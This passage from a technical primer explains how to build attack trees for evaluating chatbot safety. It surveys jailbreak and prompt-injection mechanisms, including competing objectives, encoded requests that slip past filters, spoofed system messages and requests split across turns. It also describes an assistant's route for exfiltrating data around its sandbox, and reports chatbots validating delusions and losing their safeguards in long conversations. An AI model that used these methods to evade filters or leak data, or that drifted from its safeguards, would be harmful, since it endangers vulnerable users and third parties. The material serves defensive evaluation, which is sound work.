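| Human annotators | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 18 |

JailbreakBench counts 85 successes, only 12 too many, because the successes it missed partly cancel the 30 it wrongly counted. An evaluator who wanted only an overall success rate might tolerate these errors. On an attack tree, each success is evidence for a particular leaf, so the same errors would mark some leaves as possible without good reason and leave others marked impossible when the attack works.

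Mu does not report how often the two judges disagreed with each other, but a range can be calculated from how often each differed from the human labels. JADES differed on 16 of the 330 replies and JailbreakBench on 48. Because both judges answer yes or no, they disagree exactly when one matches the human label and the other does not. They therefore disagreed on between 32 and 64 replies, or about 10% to 19%. Both used the same language model, so most of this disagreement probably comes from their judging procedures.

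The human labels depend on a definition too. Annotators of the larger set could call an attack partially successful, and Mu counted these as successes. An evaluator whose root requires complete instructions would count them as failed attacks, and every judge's error rate would change. Mu acknowledges that the larger set may favour JADES, whose developers created it, but JADES did just as well on the other set.

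People do not always agree about the reasons for a verdict. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.88 on whether a reply was a violation, but only 0.63 on enablement and 0.54 on legitimization. Two reviewers can agree that an attack succeeded and disagree about which root it reached. The evaluator should record the judge and its threshold next to the root, keep the replies so that a better judge can score them later, and have a person read any reply that would change the mark on a leaf.

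### Failures without an attacker

An attack tree assumes that somebody wants the outcome described at its root, but some chatbot failures happen when nobody wants them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that went out of service after users reported that it kept recommending weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. The chatbot followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, but a language model could make the same mistake. A question about losing weight and its usual answer are harmless for most people, but the answer was dangerous here because the people asking were seeking help with an eating disorder.

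Other failures develop slowly. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI that same month. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for homework, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*, and later confided in it. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said he broke its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. A user in crisis may break the rules or even use a jailbreak. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who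 has described using role-play to get around a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal. For an evaluator, such a user is both the attacker and the person the safeguards are meant to protect.

OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. It also reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from the company's own tests, and the percentage improvements do not show how often the chatbot still fails.

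Besides length, the placement of warning signs can cause difficulty. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the length the same and changed only where the signs appeared. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and mentions five worrying things in passing, such as poor sleep or appetite. One version puts all five in the last message, and the other puts one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided what the chatbot's last reply should do, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Their expectations were almost the same for both versions.

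GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6% and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. The two Claude models fell less, Opus 5 from 97% to 87% and Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The judge was another Claude model, but its ratings closely matched those of a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from. The models had no system prompt or filters, so the results do not show how ChatGPT would do with its safety summaries.

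Many of these failures are omissions. A chatbot that suggests a recipe and ignores the user's distress may have written nothing that a policy forbids. One OpenAI measure, "not_unsafe", checks only that a reply contains no disallowed output, so it could miss such an omission. The root has to name the missing conduct, as in "the chatbot suggests no support to a user who has shown several signs of depression".

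Too much support can also be a failure. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as mania or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and was worst when ordinary reassurance or agreement reinforced the user's condition. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so this is weaker evidence about accidents than it may seem. But in a lawsuit described in Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), a man in California alleges that over several weeks ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ.

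A threshold is harder to set for these roots than for instructions. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was 0.41. The evaluator may need several experts to decide the expected reply in advance. Where their support workers differed, Peart and colleagues used the lower of the two expectations, so a reply counted as a failure only if it failed both standards.

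### Accidents and attacks in one tree

Engineers already use fault trees to analyse harm that nobody intends. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) is about a diagram that combines fault trees with attack trees. As *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) explains, researchers proposed this combination after seeing that security threats could cause physical harm. For example, ransomware in a hospital can make essential equipment unavailable, and patients can die as a result.

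An attack-fault tree for the eating-disorder case might look like this:

- A user with an eating disorder gets advice on losing weight (OR)
  - Someone sets out to get it from the chatbot (OR)
    - The user hides the illness and asks
    - A stranger plants the advice on a web page that the chatbot summarises
  - The chatbot gives it by accident (AND)
    - The user asks an ordinary question about food
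    - The chatbot overlooks the illness (OR)
      - The user has mentioned it only in scattered remarks
      - The safeguards have weakened over a long conversation

An ordinary attack tree would omit the branch for accidental failures, and a defence against deliberate attacks might not prevent them. For example, a filter for disguised requests will not detect one in a sincere question about food.

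The leaves need different kinds of values, because an attacker decides whether to pay the cost of an attack, while an accident has only a probability. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against merging safety and security into a single measure and offers a fast method for Pareto analysis, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all measures. If the measures are the attacker's cost and the probability of harm, the result is a list showing how much each additional expense would raise that probability. For the tree above, the list would start with a probability greater than zero at no cost, because the accident can happen without an attacker.

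### Which attacker to plan for

Schneier's marks of "possible" and "impossible" already depended on the attacker, and the same is true for a chatbot. Three profiles are enough to start with:

| Profile | What they bring | Branches to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Ordinary language, some patience, perhaps a prompt copied from a website | Asking plainly, asking again, rewording, claiming a good reason |
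| Skilled amateur | Knowledge of published techniques, free software, several accounts | Disguised requests, long planned conversations, combinations of techniques |
| Funded team | Subject experts, computing power, time | Automated search, practice on open models, splitting a task across many accounts |

The attack tree should include a leaf for the casual user who simply asks for something harmful. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, 11.08% of replies to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when a jailbreak was applied. The researchers had chosen requests that at least two models had already answered unsafely, so the rate for harmful requests in general may well be lower.

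An attacker can also make up for a lack of skill by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model. None succeeded on a single try by the StrongREJECT criteria. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once, although the researchers informally judged the share to be about 42%. A casual user might well retry a request, but probably not 100 times.

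Maple and colleagues tested against a more limited attacker, who sends one prepared message, cannot see inside the model and does not follow up. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the skilled amateur who builds up to a request over an hour, or a team that adapts its method after each refusal.

The profile also changes what counts as a useful reply. A casual user may be unable to spot a wrong step in instructions, so accuracy matters a great deal. A team of experts can correct mistakes and fill gaps, so even a partial answer is useful to them, though they may already know most of it. For harms that require specialised knowledge, such as indiscriminate weapons, the attacker who gains most from a chatbot may be a capable amateur who lacks only that knowledge. The evaluator can use one tree for all profiles by marking each leaf separately for each profile, then working out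 whether each attacker can still reach the root.

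## The branches: ways of dividing the routes

The evaluator has to choose how to divide the routes to the root, and this choice influences which attacks come to mind. For a chatbot, the main choices are to divide them by the safeguard layer the attack gets past, the channel through which the text arrives, the attacker's access to the model, the property of the model the attack exploits, or the surface technique, meaning the kind of text the attacker writes.

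Three criteria help to compare these divisions. The first is whether each red-team finding fits exactly one branch. If a finding fits several, two evaluators can file it differently, and the number of findings under each branch will mean little. The second is whether the branches stay the same after a model update. The marks on the leaves will change, but if the branches change too, the new version will be hard to compare with the old one. The third is whether each branch corresponds to a defence, so that a developer who sees many successful attacks under it knows what to repair.

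### Layers, channels and access

Dividing the tree by safeguard layer shows a developer most clearly what to fix. If many attacks get past the output filter, the people responsible for that filter need to improve it. The branches also stay the same when the model changes, because the filters and account review are part of the product around it. But an attack must get past every layer that can block an answer, so these layers belong under an AND node, and a successful attack on a fully protected chatbot fits under all of them. The evaluator still needs another principle for dividing the ways to get past each layer.

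Knowing which layer failed does not guarantee a good repair. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort defences by whether they work on the text, the model or the actions that follow. They tested eight defences for agents (language models that can use tools such as e-mail) and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters were cheap to run but failed against sophisticated attacks. Some restrictions on actions raised the running cost as much as threefold, or made the agent refuse so early that it was useless for complex tasks.

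The same survey distinguishes three channels. In direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it on a web page, in an e-mail or in other material that the model will process later. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data or with the documents it searches for answers. Each finding usually fits only one channel, and the channels change only when the product accepts a new kind of input. Dividing attacks this way also helps evaluators identify defences, such as giving text from web pages less authority than text from the user. But if a chatbot accepts only typed messages, nearly every attack falls into the same branch. If it accepts other kinds of input too, the same wording can arrive through several channels, and the evaluator may have to repeat a whole subtree under each one.

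Dividing routes by the attacker's access to the model is harder. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 9 assume the attacker can see the model's internals and 28 assume the attacker can see only its outputs. But an attacker can search for a working text on an open model and then paste it into a closed chatbot, so one finding can belong under both headings. Dividing by access also helps identify few defences beyond keeping the model's internals secret and limiting the number of attempts. Access works better as part of the attacker profile.

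Asking how attackers found their texts can still expose a gap in testing. An automated search produced the attack in 14 of the 37 papers, but Wang and colleagues report that developers still test defences mainly against handwritten attacks.

### Two causes of failure

Division by cause began with *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails for two reasons.

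One branch is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can add a harmless-looking demand that the reply begin with an agreeable phrase. The model has been trained to follow harmless instructions, and after an agreeable opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

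The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on three models of the time, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. To check the first cause, they compared attacks with altered versions of themselves. On GPT-4, demanding an agreeable opening worked for 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 2 when the attack demanded a neutral greeting instead. Rules forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked for 8, while the opposite rules worked for none. With only 32 requests, the difference between 7 and 2 is weak evidence, but the original attack worked more often than the altered version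 in both comparisons.

In one case that supports the second cause, the less capable model was safer. An attack that encoded both the request and the reply worked for 11 of the 32 requests on GPT-4, but for only one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's other replies were unclear, apparently because it could not decode the request. Improving a model's general abilities can therefore open a new route to the root without weakening any defence.

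The two causes work poorly as headings for a tree because an evaluator can't see them in a transcript. To file a finding under mismatched generalisation, the evaluator has to guess what the safety training covered, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. Wei and colleagues had the same problem and acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly. Some attacks also exploit both causes.

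Branches based on causes hold up better when models are updated. Two role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 for 75% and 53% of the requests failed every time on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack still worked on Claude. In an attack tree, the role-play leaves would be marked as working for GPT-4 and failing for Claude, but their branch would stay, and the root could still be reached through other attacks.

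Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation also help identify repairs that are unlikely to work. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model and more data won't remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the developer trains the model to do. For mismatched generalisation, they recommend safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model, since a filter can't flag a message it can't decode. Neither point identifies a specific change an engineer could make immediately.

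Their numbers come from models long out of date, but researchers still use the account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it according to the kinds of language a model's training covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with attacks that combine several techniques.

### What the text looks like

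Surface techniques are easier to recognise than causes, which makes them attractive to people who have to sort a pile of prompts. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, drew up a taxonomy for such practitioners. It covers attacks that consist of one message, and it ignores who or what wrote the message and what harm it aims at. It has five families:

- **Direct instructions** ask plainly for the unwanted reply.
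- **Encoded interactions** alter the spelling, format or code of the text.
- **Social hacking** uses persuasion, role-play or hypothetical situations.
- **Context overload** fills the prompt with a great deal of material, such as many examples.
- **Specialised tokens** are strings, often meaningless to a person, that an algorithm has usually designed.

These families overlap. Rawat and colleagues note that a specialised token can count as an encoding and that a very long role-play can resemble context overload. They also allow for a "mixed technique" that combines several families. An evaluator can expect the broad families to last through several model updates, but will have to keep adding new techniques within them.

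The division's main advantage is that different kinds of text call for different detectors. Rawat and colleagues tested several existing filters on up to 200 prompts sampled from each of a range of datasets. Llama Guard 2 caught 98% of a set of plainly harmful requests but only 3% of a set of jailbreak prompts, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 1% of the first set and 79% of the second. An average over all attacks could therefore hide an almost complete failure against one kind. The results do not show that these five families are the right ones, because the datasets do not correspond exactly to them.

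The product also determines which branches matter. Rawat and colleagues suggest that a defence against encoding or context overload may be redundant if an application accepts only short English sentences. The evaluator could mark the leaves for those attacks as impossible for that application and keep them for others.

Maple and colleagues assign each attack to a single leaf, the one that describes its dominant mechanism, even if the attack could fit more than one branch. Their benchmark's taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves. Every finding then belongs to one branch, and different laboratories can compare their counts. However, the record omits everything else the attack did, and someone has to decide which mechanism was dominant.

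### Six mechanisms of prompt injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, keep every label that applies to an attack. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection. They excluded benchmarks devoted to jailbreaks because these contain no application or user instructions to override, but they included techniques that began as jailbreaks if people also use them for injection.

One way to divide the routes is to imagine an attacker with a fixed request, such as getting an e-mail assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. This differs from collecting attacks and grouping them. The model's handling of an instruction can be described as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises it as an instruction and ranks it against the others, weighs the reasons for complying,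 judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its reply. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives the attacker one mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the attacker changes | Why it can work | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them poorly from other text | Training in which instructions take priority; detecting when the model leaves its task |
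| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation | Marking or separating untrusted text |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can interpret the text | The model can understand forms that checks and safety training rarely cover | Decoding and normalising text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models learn from human writing, and their training rewards helpfulness | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
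| Scenario framing | The situation or role | Safety behaviour depends partly on the usual role of an assistant | Training for consistent conduct across situations; limits on personas |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Models learn to follow formats and tend to continue what they have started | Output filters; limits on who can dictate the reply's opening |

Damianakis and Psounis based the six decisions on how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks other researchers had documented. They present the decisions as a simplified account of a model's behaviour and say nothing about its internal workings. They do not insist on the number six. They write that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but would lose the distinction between giving a reason and changing the situation. They would add a seventh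 class only for a new mechanism that appears in at least three independent sources, does not fit an existing class, and needs its own kind of defence.

The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Written rules separate cases that look alike. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, while the same claim in text that imitates a system message is structural spoofing. Arguing that the model should not refuse is also social engineering, but simply forbidding a refusal is output coercion.

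A label applies to a short stretch of text, so one attack can have several labels. A whole attack often doesn't fit in a single branch, but most of its pieces do. The exception is obfuscation, which rewrites words that may also belong to another class.

The headings should survive model updates, though this is less certain. The mechanisms depend on tendencies that most language models share, but Damianakis and Psounis caution that the same forgery may succeed on one model and fail on another, and that their classes don't show which models it will work on.

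PIAtlas leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the text. In an attack tree, the attacker's aim is already in the root and the search method can go in the attacker profile, so leaving out delivery is more serious. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none needed more than three of the six mechanisms. In many of them, the attacker used plain wording but hid it from people or got the assistant to retrieve it. A tree built only from the six mechanisms would put such an attack in the same leaf as a plain command typed by a user.

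### What benchmarks and attackers use

To see which mechanisms occur in practice, Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets of attack instructions. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and removing them left 444,498 distinct entries. About 94% of these come from public competitions and games, whose entries include many failed attacks and some texts that aren't attacks. In the two competitions that recorded results, only 2.2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective.

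They then labelled 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 come from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated e-mail assistant and could adapt to its defences.

| Mechanism | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|
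| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Only one mechanism | 38.3% | 4.0% |

Nearly every injection counts as instruction manipulation, because every injection gives an instruction and a plain command with no other feature receives this label. A single branch for it would hold almost all the findings and do little to separate them. An evaluator would do better to divide it from the start into techniques, such as cancelling earlier instructions or presenting the request as a step in the user's own task.

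The largest difference is in obfuscation, which is rare in the benchmarks and common in the competition. Structural spoofing and social engineering are also about twice as common in the competition. Four benchmarks often used to test agent defences each contain only two to four of the six mechanisms, and none contains scenario framing. A defence can therefore score well on one of these benchmarks even though whole branches of an attack tree were not tested.

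A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels, and the first author checked 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes but assigned exactly the same techniques to only 56% of the templates, so the technique labels are much less dependable. Correcting the competition figures for these differences lowers obfuscation to about 63% and social engineering to about 59%, but the contrast remains.

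The cause of the contrast is less clear. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the mechanisms that benchmarks neglect, but they acknowledge that one competition is not enough evidence. The competition also differs from the benchmarks in its subject, since every attack had to arrive as an e-mail. The figures count attempts, most of which failed, so an evaluator can reasonably use them to decide which branches need more tests, but not to assign a probability to a leaf. The percentages are an even weaker guide for a chatbot tree about harmful content, because they leave out the jailbreak benchmarks.

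Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, including several for jailbreaks. Of their 1,488 categories, 779 fit at least one of the six classes. The other 709 concern something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel. Wei and colleagues' two causes are among those 709, because they explain why an attack works rather than how someone built it. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for structural spoofing, fewer than for any other class.

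No category required a seventh class. This gives some support for using the six classes as headings, even on a jailbreak tree, but it is not a strict test, because Damianakis and Psounis placed the categories themselves and the instruction manipulation class is broad enough to include almost any instruction that fits nowhere else.

They also tried to group the benchmark templates automatically by text similarity, instructing the software to focus on rhetorical strategy. With ten groups, two templates that used the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but 0.3% of the time if they came from different benchmarks. Pairs chosen at random shared a group 15% of the time. The grouping reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the technique. An evaluator who merges findings from several red teams should therefore expect automatic grouping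 to separate them by team more than by attack.

### Combining the divisions

None of the divisions passes all three tests:

| Division | Does a finding fit one branch? | Does the branch survive a model update? | Does it point to a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard layer | No, a success gets past every layer | Yes, until the product changes | Yes, to a particular component |
| Channel | Usually | Yes, until the product accepts new inputs | Yes, if the product takes in outside material |
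| Attacker's access | Often not, because attackers reuse texts | Yes | Barely |
| Cause of the failure | Often not, and the evaluator has to infer it | Yes, while training methods stay similar | Only to a general kind of repair |
| Mechanism, as in PIAtlas | Often not, though most pieces of it do | Probably | Yes, to a kind of defence |
| Surface technique | Often not | The broad families, probably | Yes, to a kind of detector |

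A tree can use different divisions at different levels. The layers make a good top level because they show what an attacker has to get past. Under each layer, the branches can be mechanisms and the leaves can be surface techniques. Channels need their own branches only if the chatbot takes in material from outside the conversation. The two causes need no branches, but they help the evaluator judge whether a repair will last.

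### From a taxonomy to an attack tree

Lines mean different things in taxonomies and attack trees, although the diagrams look alike and Rawat and colleagues call theirs a "taxonomy tree". In a taxonomy, a line from "obfuscation" to "encoding" means that encoding is a kind of obfuscation, whereas a line in an attack tree means that the lower node is a way, or part of a way, to reach the upper one. An evaluator who copies a taxonomy under a root and treats every division as an OR node gets a tree in which each technique is a complete attack. PIAtlas would then yield 34 one-step attacks, although about 62% of its benchmark templates and 96% of its competition templates use more than one mechanism.

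To convert a taxonomy into an attack tree, the evaluator first has to replace categories with goals. For example, "obfuscation" describes a text, so it could be replaced with "get the request to the model in disguise", which is something an attacker can achieve. One category may become several nodes. Obfuscation includes both disguising a request, which can get it past an input filter, and asking for a disguised reply, which can get the reply past an output filter, so the two belong in different parts of the tree.

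AND nodes have to show which steps depend on each other. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for 3 of the 32 harmful requests, encoding only the reply worked for 2, and encoding both worked for 11. A list of separate techniques would miss most of that effect.

Finally, the evaluator has to add preconditions, which are facts about the product or the attacker that must hold before a step can work. With all three additions, the category of obfuscation might become this part of a tree:

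- Get the request to the model in disguise (AND)
  - Disguise the request (OR)
    - Encode it
    - Reword it
    - Translate it
  - The input filter does not recognise the disguised request
  - The model understands it

The attacker controls only the first of the three children. The other two depend on the filter and the model, so they can change without anyone inventing a new attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not meet the last condition for the encoded requests, but GPT-4 did. An evaluator who had recorded that condition for the older model would have known to test the leaf again as soon as GPT-4 was released.

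## Building a tree: procedure, a worked example and a published case

Security analysts usually draw the system and list what could go wrong with each part before they start the tree, because an evaluator who works from memory may write down only the attacks they have already heard of. They then state the root, divide it until each leaf is something a tester can act on, and have a second person extend the tree.

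### Drawing the system and listing threats

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram. It shows the people and outside services that interact with the system, the programs that process data and the stores that hold it, with arrows for data moving between them. The analyst then marks trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system with different levels of privilege. Data that crosses a trust boundary needs checking. A chatbot, for example, has one between the user and the company's web page, because anyone can type anything into the page.

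How an analyst draws the language model in the system diagram affects which threats they find. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, used STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They drew the model as a process, for which they check all six. They also considered drawing it as a data store, which would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had used an outside provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. They count prompt injection as tampering, so it would not have been on the model's own list, and an analyst would have had to notice it on the arrow leading to the model.

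Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that parts inside the same boundary can trust each other, which is reasonable for two programs on one company's server. But the system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one run of text, so a line on the diagram cannot separate them there. The evaluator should therefore note, next to the model on the diagram, which of its inputs an outsider can write.

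The analyst can fill in the threats from published catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a shorter checklist for the language-model part of a system: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack intends the list as an aid to thinking and warns that a specific threat may be hard to assign to any one category. Prompt injection is the most directly useful category for a tree about safety behaviour, because his description of it includes jailbreaks. Hallucination is also relevant, but it can help the defender, because false instructions are less useful to an attacker.

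A list arranged by component can contain the same attack twice. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection both in the data flowing from the user to the web application and in the model. They recommend an input filter for the data flow and further training for the model, and point out that the people responsible often work in separate teams. On an attack tree, the two entries become conditions under one AND node.

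### Stating the root and dividing it

In his book, Shostack recommends using an attacker's goal or a high-impact action as the root. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose one. The analyst asks the system's owner how bad it would be if someone read, altered or blocked access to each valuable thing in the system, and uses the most serious outcomes as roots. The paper's scale measures disruption, financial loss and damage to reputation. The person harmed by a chatbot's answer is often someone outside the company, such as a stalker's victim, so an evaluator of safety behaviour must also ask about harm to others.

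Van hamme and colleagues put the objectives an attacker must achieve below the root, followed by techniques for achieving them and then "vectors", the concrete forms a technique can take in the system being analysed. Shostack allows the nodes below the root to come from either brainstorming or a ready-made division, such as people, process and technology.

The analyst should write AND or OR beside every node that has children. Shostack outlines an attack on voting equipment with "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" under the root, but without an AND or OR there, a reader cannot tell whether the attacker needs both. He advises using only OR nodes, which makes a tree easier to follow, but this does not suit a chatbot, because its layers belong under an AND node.

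### When to stop dividing

Shostack gives no rule for when a tree is finished. He suggests asking whether each node could happen in another way, then checking the tree against the published literature, a library of attacks or STRIDE. He also has reservations about the whole method, and writes that "despite their surface appeal, it is very hard to create attack trees".

For a chatbot, a practical rule is to stop dividing a node when a tester can try it and report whether it worked. "Persuade the model" is too broad, because a tester who tries flattery and fails has learned nothing about claims of urgency. The exact wording of one successful message is too narrow, because the next update may block those words but not the method. "Claim a professional need for the information" is about right. The evaluator can also leave a node undivided if all its children would get the same mark and call for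 the same defence.

An example from Van hamme and colleagues shows how an analyst who stops too early can miss routes of attack. They analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and send messages, as a software developer might use it to answer customers' e-mails. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records has to manipulate the model and get the records out. The developer can run the assistant's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment without network access. But the assistant's messages leave from outside the sandbox, so an attacker could still get the records out by e-mail or through a link in a chat message. If the tree stopped at "get the records out", the analyst could miss these routes and the sandbox might look like a complete defence. Van hamme and colleagues left the risk at its highest level until the developer also restricted who could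 receive e-mails and checked outgoing links.

How finely to divide a branch also depends on who can fix the problems in it. Shostack complains that many of the problems found with attack trees are ones the analyst's company cannot fix. For example, a thief might cool a computer's memory chips and remove them. A company that makes word processors will see this as a problem for the operating system's makers, who will see it as one for the hardware's makers. A company that rents a language model from its developer cannot retrain it, so it might leave the ways of making the model comply fairly general and divide the branches for its own filters more finely. The developer would do the opposite.

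### Giving the tree to a second person

Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, found that building a tree relies on personal experience, so trees by different people vary widely. A second person is therefore useful because they will probably think of different attacks. They should list their attacks before seeing the first person's tree, because its headings might lead them to the same ideas.

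Drawing the tree as a group may work less well. Shostack describes a team that built a large set of trees about threats to US elections. They collected threats from the literature, brainstorming and their own research, then tried to sort them into a tree as a group with a facilitator. This failed, and individuals had to do the sorting. Shostack concludes that organising a tree may require one person or a very close-knit team.

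Even two people will miss attacks. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees are only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and catalogues. They argue that a tree at least makes gaps easy to find, because when someone publishes a new technique, the analyst can see which objectives it serves and which roots it affects.

### A tree for an invented chatbot

Suppose a chain of hardware shops runs a chatbot that answers questions about tools, locks and alarms. Its policy forbids instructions for disabling someone else's home alarm. The chatbot accepts only typed text and cannot use other programs. An input filter checks each message, and an output filter checks each reply. The evaluator might draw this tree:

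- A customer with no training gets usable instructions for disabling someone else's alarm (AND)
  - **A.** The model complies (OR)
    - **A1.** The customer gives it conflicting instructions
    - **A2.** The customer uses a form of request thinly covered in safety training
    - **A3.** The customer builds up context over several turns
    - **A4.** The customer divides the request into harmless-looking parts
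  - **B.** The filters let the exchange through (AND)
    - Input filter (OR)
      - **B1.** It cannot interpret the form of the message
      - **B2.** It finds nothing suspicious in any single message
    - Output filter (OR)
      - **B3.** It cannot interpret the form of the reply
      - **B4.** It finds nothing suspicious in any single reply
  - **C.** The answer is accurate enough to matter

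The tree leaves out account review because it cannot block an attacker's first success. It also has no branch for web pages or uploaded files because the chatbot accepts neither.

An attack needs one of the four leaves under A, one of the two for each filter, and C. The tree's nine leaves therefore give 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 attacks. In one of them, {A4, B2, B4, C}, the customer asks for the instructions in parts, no message or reply looks suspicious by itself, and the answers are correct.

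Suppose the company changes the input filter so that it checks each message together with the rest of the conversation. On the tree, this defence is a countermeasure attached to B2. That leaf occurs in eight attacks, because it can be combined with any of the four leaves under A and either of the two for the output filter. The other eight attacks use B1, and the defence does not affect them. Even if the new check never failed, a customer who could disguise the messages could still use every way of making the model comply.

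The defence may still be worth having, because a customer who splits the request into parts would now also have to disguise them, and the model might fail to interpret the disguised parts. A defence against A3 alone, such as training the model to detect when a conversation is building up to a restricted request, would affect only four of the sixteen attacks. If most real attackers use A3, however, it could prevent more harm than the defence that affects eight.

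Some of the sixteen combinations will probably not work. Conflicting instructions, for example, usually have to include the restricted request, so A1 is hard to combine with B2 in a single message. In other combinations, one action can satisfy both leaves. A customer who splits the request into harmless-looking parts may satisfy A4 and B2 together, with no extra step to get past the filter.

The total also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the leaves. A2 is too broad to test well, since it might include encoding the request, rewording it or translating it. If these become three leaves under an OR node, there are six ways to make the model comply and 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 attacks. If the evaluator instead divides A4 into "get all the parts" and "put them together" under an AND node, the tree gains a leaf but still has sixteen attacks. A higher total can therefore mean that the evaluator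 described the same attacks in more detail, even though the chatbot is no less safe.

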